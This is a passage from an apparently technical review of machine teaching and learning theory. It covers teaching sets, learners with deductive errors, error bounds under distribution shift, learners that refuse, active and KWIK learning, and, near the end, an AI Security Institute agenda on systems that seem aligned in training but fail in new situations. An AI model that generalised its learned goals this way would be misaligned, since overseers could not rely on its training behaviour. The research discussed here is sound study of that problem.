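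Every label in that lesson was correct. The harm came from giving too many of the cases that the best rule gets wrong, which are the same cases that a quiz draws to the teacher's attention. So if a learner keeps failing on the same kind of case, teaching more of that kind isn't always a good idea. If the learner's hypothesis class is too small, the teacher may have to choose between enlarging it and accepting a tolerable mistake.

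The original guarantee holds even for a learner that always picks, from the rules that fit the examples, the one that makes teaching hardest. Cicalese and colleagues also prove better bounds for a learner that prefers new rules close to its current one, and for a learner that picks at random among the rules that fit.

Freitas Filho points out that the usual aim of finding the smallest possible teaching set does not account for the time it takes to build one. His thesis proposes a method for a teacher with far more labelled data than the learner can process before a deadline. In tests with five kinds of learner on 20 datasets, the method produced more accurate rules than the alternatives he compared it with.

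### Which mistakes about the learner do most harm

A teacher's picture of the learner is usually incomplete and partly wrong, and even small gaps can make teaching much less effective. In *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018) studied a simple statistical learner that updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. They found that teaching became significantly worse when the teacher didn't know how the learner made its updates.

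Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, compared different kinds of mistake. Their learner starts by scoring each rule according to its prior beliefs. Each example that contradicts a rule multiplies the rule's score by 1 − η, where the *learning rate* η is between 0 and 1. The learner then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score. When η is 1, the learner drops a rule at the first contradiction, like the learners considered so far, but when η is lower, a rule can survive several. The teacher plans her examples in advance and wants the learner's expected error to be at most ε.

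Mistakes about the learner's prior beliefs are fairly harmless. If the teacher's estimate of every starting score is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value, the learner's error is at most ε · (1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁), where ε is the error the teacher aims for. For example, if she aims for 1% and her estimates are off by as much as half in either direction, the learner's error is at most 3%. She also doesn't use many unnecessary examples, since her set is no larger than the smallest one needed for an error of a third of 1%.

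By contrast, a teacher who overestimates the learning rate can give too few examples. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.9. She wants to cut a rival rule's score to a thousandth of its starting value and calculates that this takes three contradictions, since 0.1³ = 0.001. Three contradictions cut the score only to an eighth, and reaching her target would take ten. If the rival and the intended rule started with equal scores, the learner now picks the rival 11% of the time. With a hundred such rivals, it picks a wrong rule 93% of the time.

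Devidze and colleagues prove that the harm from misjudging η has no limit comparable to the one for misjudging prior beliefs. However small the mistake, in some problems a teacher who overestimates η leaves the learner with an error of at least one half. If she underestimates it, she may use as many examples as it would take to bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. They found that most of the damage came from stopping at the wrong time, and less from choosing the wrong examples. They suggest deciding when to stop by measuring the learner's actual progress, which again means quizzing it.

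The teacher may also know the correct labels for only some of the cases. If those cases are a large enough random sample, the learner's error stays low, but the teaching set may have to grow. In one illustration, two examples near the boundary are enough to teach the concept, but a teacher whose sample misses them needs six.

Errors about the learner's features are harder to deal with, because they make the teacher miscalculate which rules an example contradicts. Devidze and colleagues show that the damage is limited if small changes in the features alter few of any rule's answers. Even then, the bound on the learner's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − η) for each example whose answer might change. With η at 0.5, two such examples quadruple the bound.

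They tested all four kinds of mistake on a task with 160 images of moths and butterflies and 67 possible rules. Teaching still went well when the teacher misjudged the prior scores by up to 80%, had labels for as few as half the images, or worked with shifted features. When she misjudged the learning rate, teaching could go badly in either of the two ways described above. But the learner in these tests followed the mathematical model exactly. A person learning to recognise moths may not have a fixed learning rate, which is another reason to check progress directly.

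### Learners that misapply their own rules

All these methods assume that the learner can tell whether a rule fits an example. People and language models sometimes get this wrong. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, call such a mistake a *deductive error*, in contrast to the inductive error of choosing the wrong rule. They write γ(c, x) for the probability that the learner errs when applying rule c to case x.

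Suppose the teacher means "numbers ending in 7" and wants to rule out "prime numbers". The example "27 yes" rules it out in principle, because 27 isn't prime. But if the learner mistakes 27 for a prime one time in ten, the example will sometimes support the wrong rule. "13 no" is a better choice if the learner recognises 13 as prime 99 times in 100.

No set of examples can guarantee success with a learner like this, so Telle and colleagues replace the strict teaching set with a *PAC teaching set*. The teacher chooses a probability p and a level of agreement q. Her examples must ensure that, with probability at least p, the learner picks a rule that agrees with the intended concept on at least a share q of cases. What counts as agreement depends on who will use the rule. If the learner only has to name the rule and someone reliable will apply it, only the rule matters. If the learner will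 apply it, mistakes in applying it also count, so a learner that finds exactly the right rule but misapplies it to 5% of cases still disagrees with the teacher on those cases.

Deductive errors also change the effect of adding examples. Telle and colleagues describe a naive learner, which discards a rule as soon as it seems not to fit an example, and a prudent one, which picks the rule that seems to fit the most examples. Suppose there are two possible rules, which give opposite answers on two cases. The learner misjudges the first case 10% of the time and the second 20% of the time, whichever rule it is checking. Taught with the first case alone, either learner ends up with the right rule as its only choice 81% of the time. Adding the second case raises this to 89% for the prudent learner but lowers it to about 71% for the naive one, which now has two chances to discard the right rule. More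 generally, extra examples can't hurt the prudent learner as long as its error rate on each case is below one half and is the same for every rule.

To test whether real learners behave this way, Telle and colleagues ran an experiment with GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI. The concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 among the numbers from 1 to 1,000. They first measured the model's deductive errors by asking it, 20 times per question, whether each of the five divisors divides each number. Then they taught it with a single number that only one of the five divides, and asked it 100 times which of the five that was.

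The choice of number mattered a great deal. With numbers on which the model made few deductive errors, it usually named the right divisor every time, and it was never wrong in more than 10% of attempts. A teacher who ignored those errors might pick a number on which it was wrong more than half the time, and for some numbers it was wrong every time. The relationship wasn't perfect, since the model also did well on some numbers with a high rate of deductive errors. Telle and colleagues suggest that it may recognise a multiple of 5 without ever testing 7, so that its mistakes about 7 do no harm. (Their illustration is 735, which is in fact a multiple of both.)

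They then made the task harder by using two numbers, one a multiple of the target and the other not. For example, if 35 is a multiple and 49 is not, only 5 remains as a possible target. The model made more mistakes overall, and deductive errors predicted those mistakes less well, because finding the right rule had become a larger part of the difficulty.

The experimenters used a weak model because stronger models make almost no errors on this task, and they set it to reason as little as possible. With a stronger learner, the teacher would have to look for deductive errors in concepts that the learner has trouble applying.

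Measuring those errors for only five rules and 1,000 numbers took 100,000 questions in the experiment. Even when the teacher knows the error rates, searching for the best set of k examples takes time proportional to k³ · |C| · |X|^k, where |C| is the number of rules and |X| is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, moving from two examples to three multiplies the time by more than 3,000. Telle and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can remove k from the exponent. They therefore propose shortcuts. One scores each example by how likely the learner is to think that a typical rule fits it. The teacher then starts with the lowest-scoring examples, since these should rule out the most rivals.

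## Bounding disagreement on cases that were not taught

A teacher who can't test the learner on every case can still put an upper limit on the disagreement rate if she picks cases at random. She can calculate one from the teaching examples if she knows how many rules the learner's class contains. A separate test gives a tighter limit and requires no knowledge of the class. Both limits hold only for the mix of cases she sampled from.

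### What random teaching examples can prove

Suppose the teacher draws k examples independently at random from a distribution D and labels them correctly, and the learner finds a rule in its class H that fits them all. If H is finite, a three-step argument bounds how wrong that rule can be.

1. Take any rule in H that disagrees with the intended concept on more than a share ε of cases. It fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all k with probability less than (1 − ε)^k, which is at most e^(−εk).
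2. H contains at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all k examples is less than |H| · e^(−εk).
3. This last quantity equals δ when ε is ln(|H|/δ)/k.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits the examples disagrees with the intended concept on at most

ln(|H|/δ)/k

of cases. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this in *Teaching a black-box learner*, as a step in their analysis of learners that report which cases they are unsure of. The limit covers all the rules that fit, so the teacher needn't know which one the learner will prefer. An infinite class has no |H|, but its VC dimension limits how many ways its rules can label a finite sample, and that number plays a similar part.

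With δ at 5% and 500 examples, a class of a thousand rules gives a limit on disagreement of about 2%. A class of 2^1000 rules gives 139%, which is no limit, and a learner with that class can go badly wrong. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely cases and the learner can choose any of the 2^1000 ways to label them. About 606 of the cases never come up in 500 random draws, and a rule that fits every example can be wrong on all 606.

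The H in the formula is the learner's hypothesis class, but a teacher can easily use her own by mistake. She may treat her concept as one of a thousand possibilities and calculate 2% disagreement, while a learner who can label the thousand cases in any way may be wrong on 61% of them.

The proof does not assume that H contains the intended concept. That assumption only guarantees that at least one rule in H will fit the examples. When the examples are random, a learner whose class is too small therefore tends to find that none of its rules fit. If the numbers 1 to 12 are equally likely and the teacher means "3 to 8", the best threshold rule, "at least 3", fits twenty random examples only about once in 3,300 attempts.

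This guarantee doesn't apply to hand-picked examples. The teacher who gave 2, 3 and 8 and left out 9 could have added a thousand more examples from 1 to 8, and "at least 3" would have fitted them all. Step 1 assumes that each draw has the same chance of exposing a bad rule, but with hand-picked examples that chance depends on whether the teacher thinks of the cases the rule gets wrong. Choosing the examples herself may still be the best way to teach, but she can't use their number in the formula.

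Another version of the bound doesn't require counting the learner's rules. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives each rule c a weight P(c), fixed before anyone sees the examples, with the weights adding up to at most 1. A rule that fits all k examples then disagrees with the intended concept on at most (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ))/k of cases. A rule's weight can be 2^(−b), where b is the length in bits of its description in some language where no description is the beginning of another. If the learner ends up with a rule that takes 20 bits to describe, 500 examples limit the disagreement to 3.4%, even if the learner's class contains 2^1000 rules.

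To use this version, the teacher has to read the learner's final rule and find a short description of it. She may be able to do this for a small decision tree, but a neural network with millions of parameters rarely has a description short enough to help. Langford judged that bounds from training examples are often too loose to use.

### Testing on fresh cases

Once the learner has settled on a rule, the teacher can draw m new cases at random and compare its answers with hers. She is testing only one rule, so |H| drops out of the formula. If she finds no disagreement, the disagreement rate is at most ln(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. For 500 cases at 95% confidence, that is about 0.6%. This bound holds for any pair of hypothesis classes, so the learner can be a neural network, a person or a lookup table.

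A few disagreements raise the limit but still leave it low. One disagreement in 500 tests gives a limit of about 0.9%, and five give about 2.1%. Langford recommends calculating these figures exactly from the binomial distribution. Many researchers add two standard deviations to the observed error rate, which gives a margin of zero when the learner has made no errors, however short the test. Low limits require many tests. To show that a learner errs at most once in a thousand cases, the teacher needs about 3,000 tests without a disagreement, and for once in a million she needs about three million.

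The learner's rule must be final before the learner, or anyone adjusting it, sees the test cases. If a team runs 20 finished versions of a learner on the same 500 tests and keeps one that passes them all, the chance of a lucky pass is up to 20 times as great, and the limit on disagreement doubles from 0.6% to ln(20/0.05)/500, or 1.2%. If the team instead repairs the learner after each failure and reruns the same tests, neither limit applies, and the team needs new cases.

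The draws must also be independent. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his model. It can fail, as in his example of a forecaster who predicts rain, because one day's weather resembles the next day's. Frames from a single video also resemble each other, so 500 of them are closer to one test than to 500.

Finally, the teacher must be able to label every case in a random test. When she picks her own examples, she can choose clear ones, but a random test will include some she finds hard. If she skips those, the limit on disagreement applies only to the cases she is willing to judge.

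### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a spam filter is right about all English mail and wrong about all Spanish mail. A company tests it at an office where one message in a thousand is in Spanish, then installs it at a branch where one in five is. A random test of 500 messages from the first office contains no Spanish with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. If so, the filter passes, and the 0.6% limit on its error rate is correct for the first office, where the true rate is 0.1%. At the branch, the filter is wrong 20% of the time. The random-sample bound fails in the same way, because 500 teaching examples from the first office would probably have contained no Spanish mail either.

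In the tank story, the network's perfect score on 100 photographs puts a 3% limit on its error rate, but that limit no longer held once the weather stopped indicating whether tanks were present.

A teacher who knows how much the mix of cases can change can correct for it. If no case is more than C times as probable in use as in the test, then the disagreement rate in use is at most C times the rate in the test, because each case the rule gets wrong adds at most C times as much to the rate. C is called the density ratio. For the spam filter it is 200, and 200 times 0.6% is 120%, which again sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. To show that the filter is wrong on at most 5% of the branch's mail, the teacher would need about 12,000 tests at the first office without a disagreement. Sixty such tests on the branch's own mail would show the same. If some kind of case occurs in use but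 never in the test, C is infinite and no number of tests at the first office will help.

The ratio C also magnifies errors that come from the learner's hypothesis class. With all twelve numbers equally likely, the best threshold rule for "3 to 8" is "at least 3", which is wrong a third of the time. Now suppose the numbers 9 to 12 make up 80% of the cases in use, and 1 to 8 remain equally likely. C is only 2.4, but "at least 3" is now wrong 80% of the time, while "no to everything" would be wrong only 15% of the time. More examples from the old mix make the learner more likely to choose the worse of these two rules. *Domain adaptation* (2012) examines whether a larger sample can make up for coming from the wrong mix, and proves that a learner confined to a predefined class can need data from the mix met in use.

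### Where a difference in hypothesis class enters

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that separates the effect of the changed mix from the effect of the learner's class. For any rule h in H,

error in use ≤ error in the teaching mix + Δ + λ.

Δ measures how different the two mixes look to this learner. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in the teaching mix and how often they disagree in use. (The paper writes it as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.) The last term, λ, is the *joint error* of the best rule in H, which is the lowest sum of error in the teaching mix and error in use that any rule in H achieves.

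To prove the bound, let g be the rule that achieves this lowest total.

1. In use, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with g or where g itself is wrong.
2. The rate at which h and g disagree in use is at most Δ higher than the rate in the teaching mix.
3. In the teaching mix, h and g can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their errors there.

Adding these up gives h's error in the teaching mix, plus Δ, plus both of g's errors, which together make λ.

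If the intended concept stays the same and H contains it, λ is zero, because the concept makes no errors in either mix. A positive λ therefore means the concept has changed or the learner's class lacks it. A class that lacks the concept may still have a small λ if one of its rules approximates the concept well in both mixes.

For the spam filter, Δ is at most 19.9%, the change in the share of Spanish mail. If the filter's class contains the intended concept, adding the 0.6% from the test gives a limit of 20.5% at the branch, close to the actual 20%. The limit from the density ratio was 120%. But more tests at the first office can never bring the new limit below 19.9%, whereas the limit from the density ratio keeps falling as the filter passes more tests.

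Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also show how to estimate Δ without any labels. The teacher collects unlabelled cases from both mixes and looks for the pair of rules in H whose disagreements best separate one collection from the other. If the best pair puts 40% of each collection on the wrong side, Δ is about 20%. She has to add a margin for sampling error, which can be large. For a learner that uses single intervals, with 10,000 unlabelled cases from each mix, the paper's formula gives 26 percentage points at 95% confidence.

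Nobody can estimate λ this way, because it depends on the correct answers for the cases the learner meets in use. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that shows how much error λ can add. In a version with whole numbers, the cases are 1 to 1,000 and the teacher means "even". Every teaching example happens to be odd, so every label is "no", and every case in use is even. A learner with threshold rules settles on "no to everything", which fits every teaching example but is wrong on every case in use.

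The table compares this learner with one that can also use the rules "even" and "odd", assuming both have settled on "no to everything".

| | Thresholds only | Thresholds, "even" and "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the teaching mix | 0% | 0% |
| Δ | 0.2% | 100% |
| λ | 99.8% | 0% |
| Bound on the error in use | 100% | 100% |

The threshold learner can barely distinguish the two mixes, because any run of consecutive numbers contains nearly equal shares of the odd numbers and of the even numbers. The other learner has a rule that separates the mixes completely. Both learners may get every untaught case wrong, but a teacher who measures Δ will be warned only about the learner that can separate the mixes. For the threshold learner, which has the smaller class, the whole problem is in the term she can't measure.

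Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this problem without seeing labelled cases from the new mix, even under *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes but the labelling rule doesn't, as in this example. Suppose a second teacher means "no to everything". She labels the odd numbers as the first teacher does, and the unlabelled even numbers are also the same. Whatever the learner answers about the even numbers, its error rates under the two teachers add to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time for one of them. Green and grue pose the same difficulty. By a similar argument, a small λ isn't enough either when Δ is large. When both are small, simply fitting the teaching examples works.

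A common remedy is to give more weight to the teaching examples that resemble the cases in use. This can help, but it can also do great harm. Suppose a learner has rules of the form "at most t", the cases are 1 to 100, and the teacher says no to 71 to 90 and yes to everything else. The rule with the fewest errors is "at most 70", which is wrong only on 91 to 100. If the cases in use all come from 91 to 100, that rule is always wrong, and reweighting the examples leads the learner to "at most 100", which is always right. But if the correct answer for those cases has changed to no, the original rule is always right and the new one is always wrong. The learner receives the same labelled examples and the same unlabelled cases in both situations, so it can't tell whether to reweight.

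### Newer bounds and learners that refuse

Research since 2025 has tightened the other terms in the bound, but λ remains. Suppose the best rule in H is wrong on 10% of cases and the mix of cases doesn't change. A learner that finds this rule has an error of 10%, but the bound allows 30%, because λ counts that 10% twice and the learner's own error adds it a third time. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the learner's own error from the sum, lowering the bound to 20%.

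For every rule f in H, his learner tries to make its own rule h disagree with f in use at most as often as f is wrong about the teaching examples, plus a small ε. It aims for this property rather than low error, and can check it from labelled teaching examples and unlabelled cases from use. If the property holds, h's error in use is at most f's error in the teaching mix, plus f's error in use, plus ε. For the rule f with the lowest joint error, that sum is λ + ε. If the mixes differ too much for the learner to achieve the property, the bound again includes a term like Δ.

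Stavropoulos works within a framework called testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner examines the unlabelled cases from use and either supplies a rule with a guarantee or rejects the whole collection. The learner must accept when the mix of cases is the same in training and use, so it cannot always refuse. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) provides methods of this kind for neural networks. When the training data are bounded, these methods run as fast as the best known methods for learning without shift.

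Rejecting every message from the branch because some are in Spanish would be crude. Other learners refuse individual cases. They may refuse at most a share ε of the teaching mix, and in use they may answer wrongly on at most a share ε of cases. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient way to turn a learner that accepts or rejects a whole collection into one that refuses individual cases. When the original learner rejects a collection, it has detected a difference between the mixes, though perhaps a faint one. The method repeats the test on smaller and smaller groups of cases to find the regions where cases from use far outnumber teaching cases, and it refuses only the cases in those regions. The spam filter would then refuse the Spanish mail and sort the rest.

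Earlier research had shown that refusing case by case is computationally hard even for rules with a straight boundary, so the conversion implies that all-or-nothing refusal is hard too. Efficient methods need either an assumption about the mix of teaching cases or, as Klivans and colleagues show for straight boundaries, a learner that can ask for labels on cases it chooses.

The right to refuse protects a teacher from new kinds of case that the learner can recognise as new, but not from a hypothesis class that lacks the concept. Klivans and colleagues' definition assumes that a rule in the class produces the labels, and the versions without this assumption add λ to the permitted error. The threshold learner with the odd and even numbers would detect almost no change, accept the cases, and get them all wrong without breaking its guarantee.

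*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) replaces λ with a direct measure of how much the labels have changed, which one can estimate from samples. The samples must include correct labels from the new mix, because without them we again could not tell apart the two teachers of odd and even numbers. Even a few such labels can be very informative. In that example, the single label "2 yes" refutes "no to everything".

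If the teacher has many old examples and only a few new ones, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues suggest that the learner minimise α times its error on the new examples plus (1 − α) times its error on the old ones. This weighted error differs from the true error in use by at most (1 − α)(Δ + λ), apart from sampling error. A higher α reduces the harm from a changed mix of cases but makes the learner rely more on a small sample. In a test on classifying opinions as positive or negative, intermediate values of α worked better than using either set alone.

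### Three foundations for safe concept learning

Learning theory offers three kinds of guarantee for a machine that must learn a concept such as "harmful" and then act on it. They differ in what they assume about future cases.

Most of the bounds above belong to the theory of *uniform convergence*, in which the error on a sample is close to the true error for every rule in the class at once. The machine's error on the sample is then a good guide to its error on new cases, as long as they come from the mix it learned from. Yudkowsky's objection to concepts learned by induction applies here, because a machine that acts on the world, especially one that can do new things, is likely to meet cases from a different mix.

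*Online learning* drops the assumption about the mix. The learner answers one case at a time, and the teacher gives the correct answer after each. An adversary may choose the cases. If the class contains the intended concept, the learner can give the answer that most rules in its version space give. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so a learner with a thousand rules makes at most nine mistakes, however long it runs and however the mix changes. If the class lacks the concept, the learner can still limit its *regret*, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule in the class. For some classes, the regret after T cases is at most a constant times √T. With a constant of 1, the learner makes at most 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases and 1,000 in a million.

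Nobody can predict when those mistakes will happen. Nine mistakes hardly matter in a spam filter, but one may be too many if the decision is irreversible. If the learner has seen nothing like that decision before, online learning gives no reason to expect the right answer the first time. The teacher also has to supply the correct answer after every case, or the learner stops improving.

In *active learning*, the learner asks about cases on which its remaining rules disagree. In the best case, each answer eliminates half of the rules, so ten questions single out one rule in a thousand. A learner that waits until all its remaining rules agree could in principle learn the concept without making a mistake. In the worst case, no question eliminates more than one rule. A class has this problem if it contains a simple rule and a copy of that rule for every possible exception, as with the single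 fraudulent bank transfer. A class of all computer programs contains many such copies. The learner could prefer rules with short descriptions, which would favour the rule without exceptions, but it is an open question whether this preference is safe.

The guarantee of learning without mistakes also depends on the hypothesis class containing the intended concept. If it doesn't, the remaining rules may all give the same wrong answer, and the learner will see no reason to ask.

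*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several of these gaps as open problems. It starts from the fact that training examples fix a system's behaviour on only a small fraction of possible inputs, and the system's inductive biases determine the rest. AISI asks when a neural network that seems aligned with its developers' aims in training stops being aligned in new situations. It notes that researchers mostly explain such failures afterwards, for instance by pointing to a brittle shortcut, and wants quantitative theories that could have predicted them. One of its more modest requests is for the simplest artificial setting in which failure on new inputs is the most probable outcome of training.

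Other items concern rare errors. Some proposed training methods come with a proof that the system will be honest in all but a share ε of cases. AISI asks how to keep the error rate at ε once the system is in use, and how to restrict what the system can do in the remaining cases. Because online training limits only the average number of errors, the agenda suggests applying similar techniques to proposed actions before the system carries them out. This would address the timing problem if the overseer can judge proposed actions as accurately as completed ones.

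AISI is also interested in systems that decline to answer. Refusals reduce risk, but they keep the system and its overseer from learning from the hardest cases. In its agenda, AISI asks for methods that let a system decline a case while its overseer still learns as much as possible and total regret stays bounded.

AISI asks for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, even if the environment contains irreversible traps and the truth lies outside the learner's hypothesis class. This is its closest request to the problem of mismatched classes, and it knows of no earlier work on the question. It suggests using a password-guessing game as a test. Ordinary online learning can't meet this request, because the learner finds out about a mistake by making it and can't recover from a trap. The learner would need another source of information about the trap, such as an assumption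 built in by its designers or an answer from a person it can ask in advance.

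## Letting the learner ask about cases the examples leave open

A learner can help choose the examples by pointing out the cases it can't yet classify. The teacher then only has to label those cases. This works well only if the learner's class contains the intended concept.

### Asking only where the remaining rules differ

The *region of disagreement* is the set of cases on which at least two rules in the version space give different answers. After the four examples in the 1-to-12 exercise, this region is empty for the single-interval learner but contains all eight untaught numbers for the two-interval learner.

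A machine can check whether a case is open without listing its rules. It adds the case to its examples with the label "yes" and looks for a rule that fits them all, then changes the label to "no" and looks again. If it finds a rule both times, the case is open. If it finds one only once, the examples already determine the label.

The *Cohn-Atlas-Ladner procedure*, which David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published in 1994, goes through the cases in random order and asks for a label only if the case is still open. Suppose the teacher means "3 to 8" and the order is 6, 11, 2, 9, 4, 12, 8, 1, 7, 3, 10, 5. The single-interval learner asks about the first five numbers. It skips 12, because an interval that contains 6 but not 11 can't contain 12. Of the remaining numbers, it asks only about 8 and 3 and infers the labels of the others.

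| Rules the learner can consider | Numbers it asks about | Wrong answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "x is at least t" | 4 (6, 2, 4 and 3) | 4 |
| One interval | 7 | 0 |
| Up to two intervals | 12 | 0 |

If the class contains the target, the procedure eliminates every wrong rule. Each wrong rule differs from the target on some case. If the rule has survived until the learner reaches the first such case in the order, that case is open, so the learner asks about it and the answer eliminates the rule.

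The number of questions depends on the *disagreement coefficient*, θ, which Steve Hanneke introduced. For any r, consider the rules that differ from the target on at most r cases. The number of cases on which at least one of these rules differs from the target, divided by r, gives a ratio, and θ is the largest value of this ratio over all r. For thresholds, θ is 2, because moving a threshold by up to r cases in either direction affects 2r cases. For "3 to 8", θ is 4 among single intervals, which have two ends to move. Among pairs of intervals, θ is 12, because for each of the twelve numbers some rule differs from the target on that number alone.

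With m cases, the expected number of questions is at most

2 + θ · ln(m) · ln(|H| · m),

as Dasgupta and colleagues prove in *Teaching a black-box learner*. Their proof builds on the bound for random examples. After k random cases, every rule still in the version space probably differs from the target on at most (m/k) · ln(|H|/δ) cases. By the definition of θ, the mistakes of all these rules together cover at most θ times that many cases. So the chance that the next case is open is at most about θ · ln(|H|/δ)/k. Adding up these chances over all the cases gives the factor ln(m), and setting δ to 1/m gives the last factor.

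For a million cases, a thousand rules and θ = 2, the limit is about 575 questions. That is somewhat more than the interactive teaching algorithm's limit, but the learner checks each case only once, and the teacher labels only the cases the learner asks about. The limit is also loose. For thresholds on a million numbers, with the boundary near the middle, the expected number of questions is about 27. A learner that could choose the order and always asked about the middle of the remaining gap would need about 20.

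### Certainty in a learner whose class is too small

The threshold learner asked the fewest questions and was the only one to end up wrong. Once it knew that 6 was a yes, all its remaining rules classified 9, 11 and 12 as yes, so it never asked about them. The two examples "2 no" and "3 yes" would leave it only the rule "at least 3" and make it just as certain about 12. Agreement among the remaining rules is evidence that they are right only if the learner's hypothesis class contains the intended concept.

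Letting this learner choose its questions also hides the fault that random examples would soon have revealed, because the learner never asks for the labels that would refute its whole hypothesis class. The teacher can guard against this by labelling a few randomly chosen cases that the learner considers settled. Four of the threshold learner's eight settled answers are wrong, so checking three at random would reveal a mistake 93% of the time.

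### Why rich classes ask too much

Giving the learner a richer hypothesis class makes it less likely that the intended concept is missing, but it can make the learner ask about almost every case, since each answer may eliminate only one rule. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, point out that if exactly one of 2^n cases is a yes, a learner that must never be wrong may need 2^n − 1 questions, which is more than a million for n = 20. A learner that answers no until it is wrong makes one mistake and then knows the rule.

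They show that allowing even a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of questions. A learner with a million rules and one permitted mistake counts how many of its remaining rules give the less popular answer. If at least a thousand do, it asks, and the reply eliminates at least a thousand rules. Otherwise it gives the more popular answer, and if that is wrong, fewer than a thousand rules are left. It therefore asks at most about 2,000 questions, compared with 999,999 if it may make no mistakes. With two permitted mistakes, the limit is 300.

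A learner can also ask fewer questions by preferring simple rules. Specifying a single fraudulent transfer among a million bank transfers takes about 20 extra bits, so a learner that halves a rule's weight for every bit gives each one-exception rule about a millionth of the weight of "no fraud". It then puts the chance that any particular transfer is the exception at about one in two million, which may be too low to justify a question. But the one-exception rules together weigh almost as much as "no fraud", so by the learner's own estimate, there is nearly an even chance that one of its million answers is wrong.

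This preference does not help when the wrong rule is the simpler one. In the tank story, "bright picture" is a much simpler rule than "no tank". A learner that ignores complicated rules would ignore the rule the researchers meant and have nothing to ask about.

### Knows what it knows

The Cohn-Atlas-Ladner bound assumes a random order, but a learner that acts on the world influences which cases it sees. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) illustrates the danger with a traveller who repeatedly crosses a network of roads and learns the cost of each road only by using it. The traveller takes a route that costs 13, fits plausible road costs to what it has seen, and estimates that another route costs 14. That route costs 12, but the traveller never tries it, so it never discovers the mistake. A better learner would have noticed that its data did not constrain the cost of one road.

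Their framework, *KWIK learning* (for "knows what it knows"), lets an adversary choose both the target and the order of the cases. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know", after which it observes the correct answer, perhaps with some noise. It has to meet two conditions:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives during the whole run is within ε of the truth.
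2. The number of times it says "I don't know" stays below a fixed limit, which should grow only moderately as ε and δ shrink and the class becomes more complex.

For a finite class and labels without noise, the learner can use a simple method: it answers when all its remaining rules agree and otherwise says "I don't know". The label it then receives eliminates at least one rule, so it says this at most |H| − 1 times. In one of the paper's examples, one of a bar's 20 regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. More than a million different groups of regulars could be at the bar, but there are only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The owner can therefore learn to predict every fight after saying "I don't know" at most 379 times.

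Even very simple classes can reach the limit of |H| − 1. If the threshold learner sees the numbers 1 to 12 in rising order and each answer is no, it has to ask about all twelve. With a million numbers it would ask a million times, compared with about 27 times if they came in random order. Li and colleagues also show that some concepts are exponentially harder to learn without mistakes, such as a rule that requires several features to be present together. With n features, a learner that may guess needs to make at most n + 1 mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" a number of times proportional to 2^(n/2).

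KWIK learning assumes that the learner's hypothesis class contains the target. If it doesn't, the limit on how often the learner can say "I don't know" still applies, so the learner eventually stops asking for labels even though its answers may be wrong. It notices the problem only if a label it asked for contradicts every rule it has left.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, drop this assumption and let the learner's best rule be slightly wrong. They found that learning can then be substantially slower, even on simple problems. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, write that if the rules are weighted sums of features, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of features.

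### Identifying ambiguous inductions

Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees like KWIK's for advanced AI systems, where a single error may be disastrous. They call the problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. A system should detect when its examples fit more than one plausible concept and ask which one the teacher meant. In the tank story, it would detect that no photograph showed a tank in sunshine, find or create such a photograph, and ask for its label. That label would rule out either "tank" or "weather" as the intended concept.

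This is harder than finding open cases. A learner that already favours "cloudy" could use its questions to ask about pictures of intermediate brightness with no tanks in them, and the teacher would answer no each time. The learner would learn ever more precisely how dark a picture has to be, without testing whether the teacher meant darkness at all.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares imagines a system that asks its programmers about wind patterns for a week, then about differences in elevation for another. The programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether human-shaped things need brains. People find it obvious which of these questions matters most, but a learner with different features and priorities may not. Soares thinks there may be a compact criterion for identifying the most important ambiguities, but leaves finding it as an open problem.

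Taylor and colleagues review the available methods and find each inadequate. A Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, can recognise its uncertainty about the weather if it has a variable for light levels, but it is hard to choose the right variables in advance. Methods that give a set of answers that contains the right one 95% of the time still permit too many errors. Active learners usually assume either a very simple hypothesis class or a fixed mix of cases, but the learner itself may change the mix, for instance by prompting an enemy to disguise its tanks.

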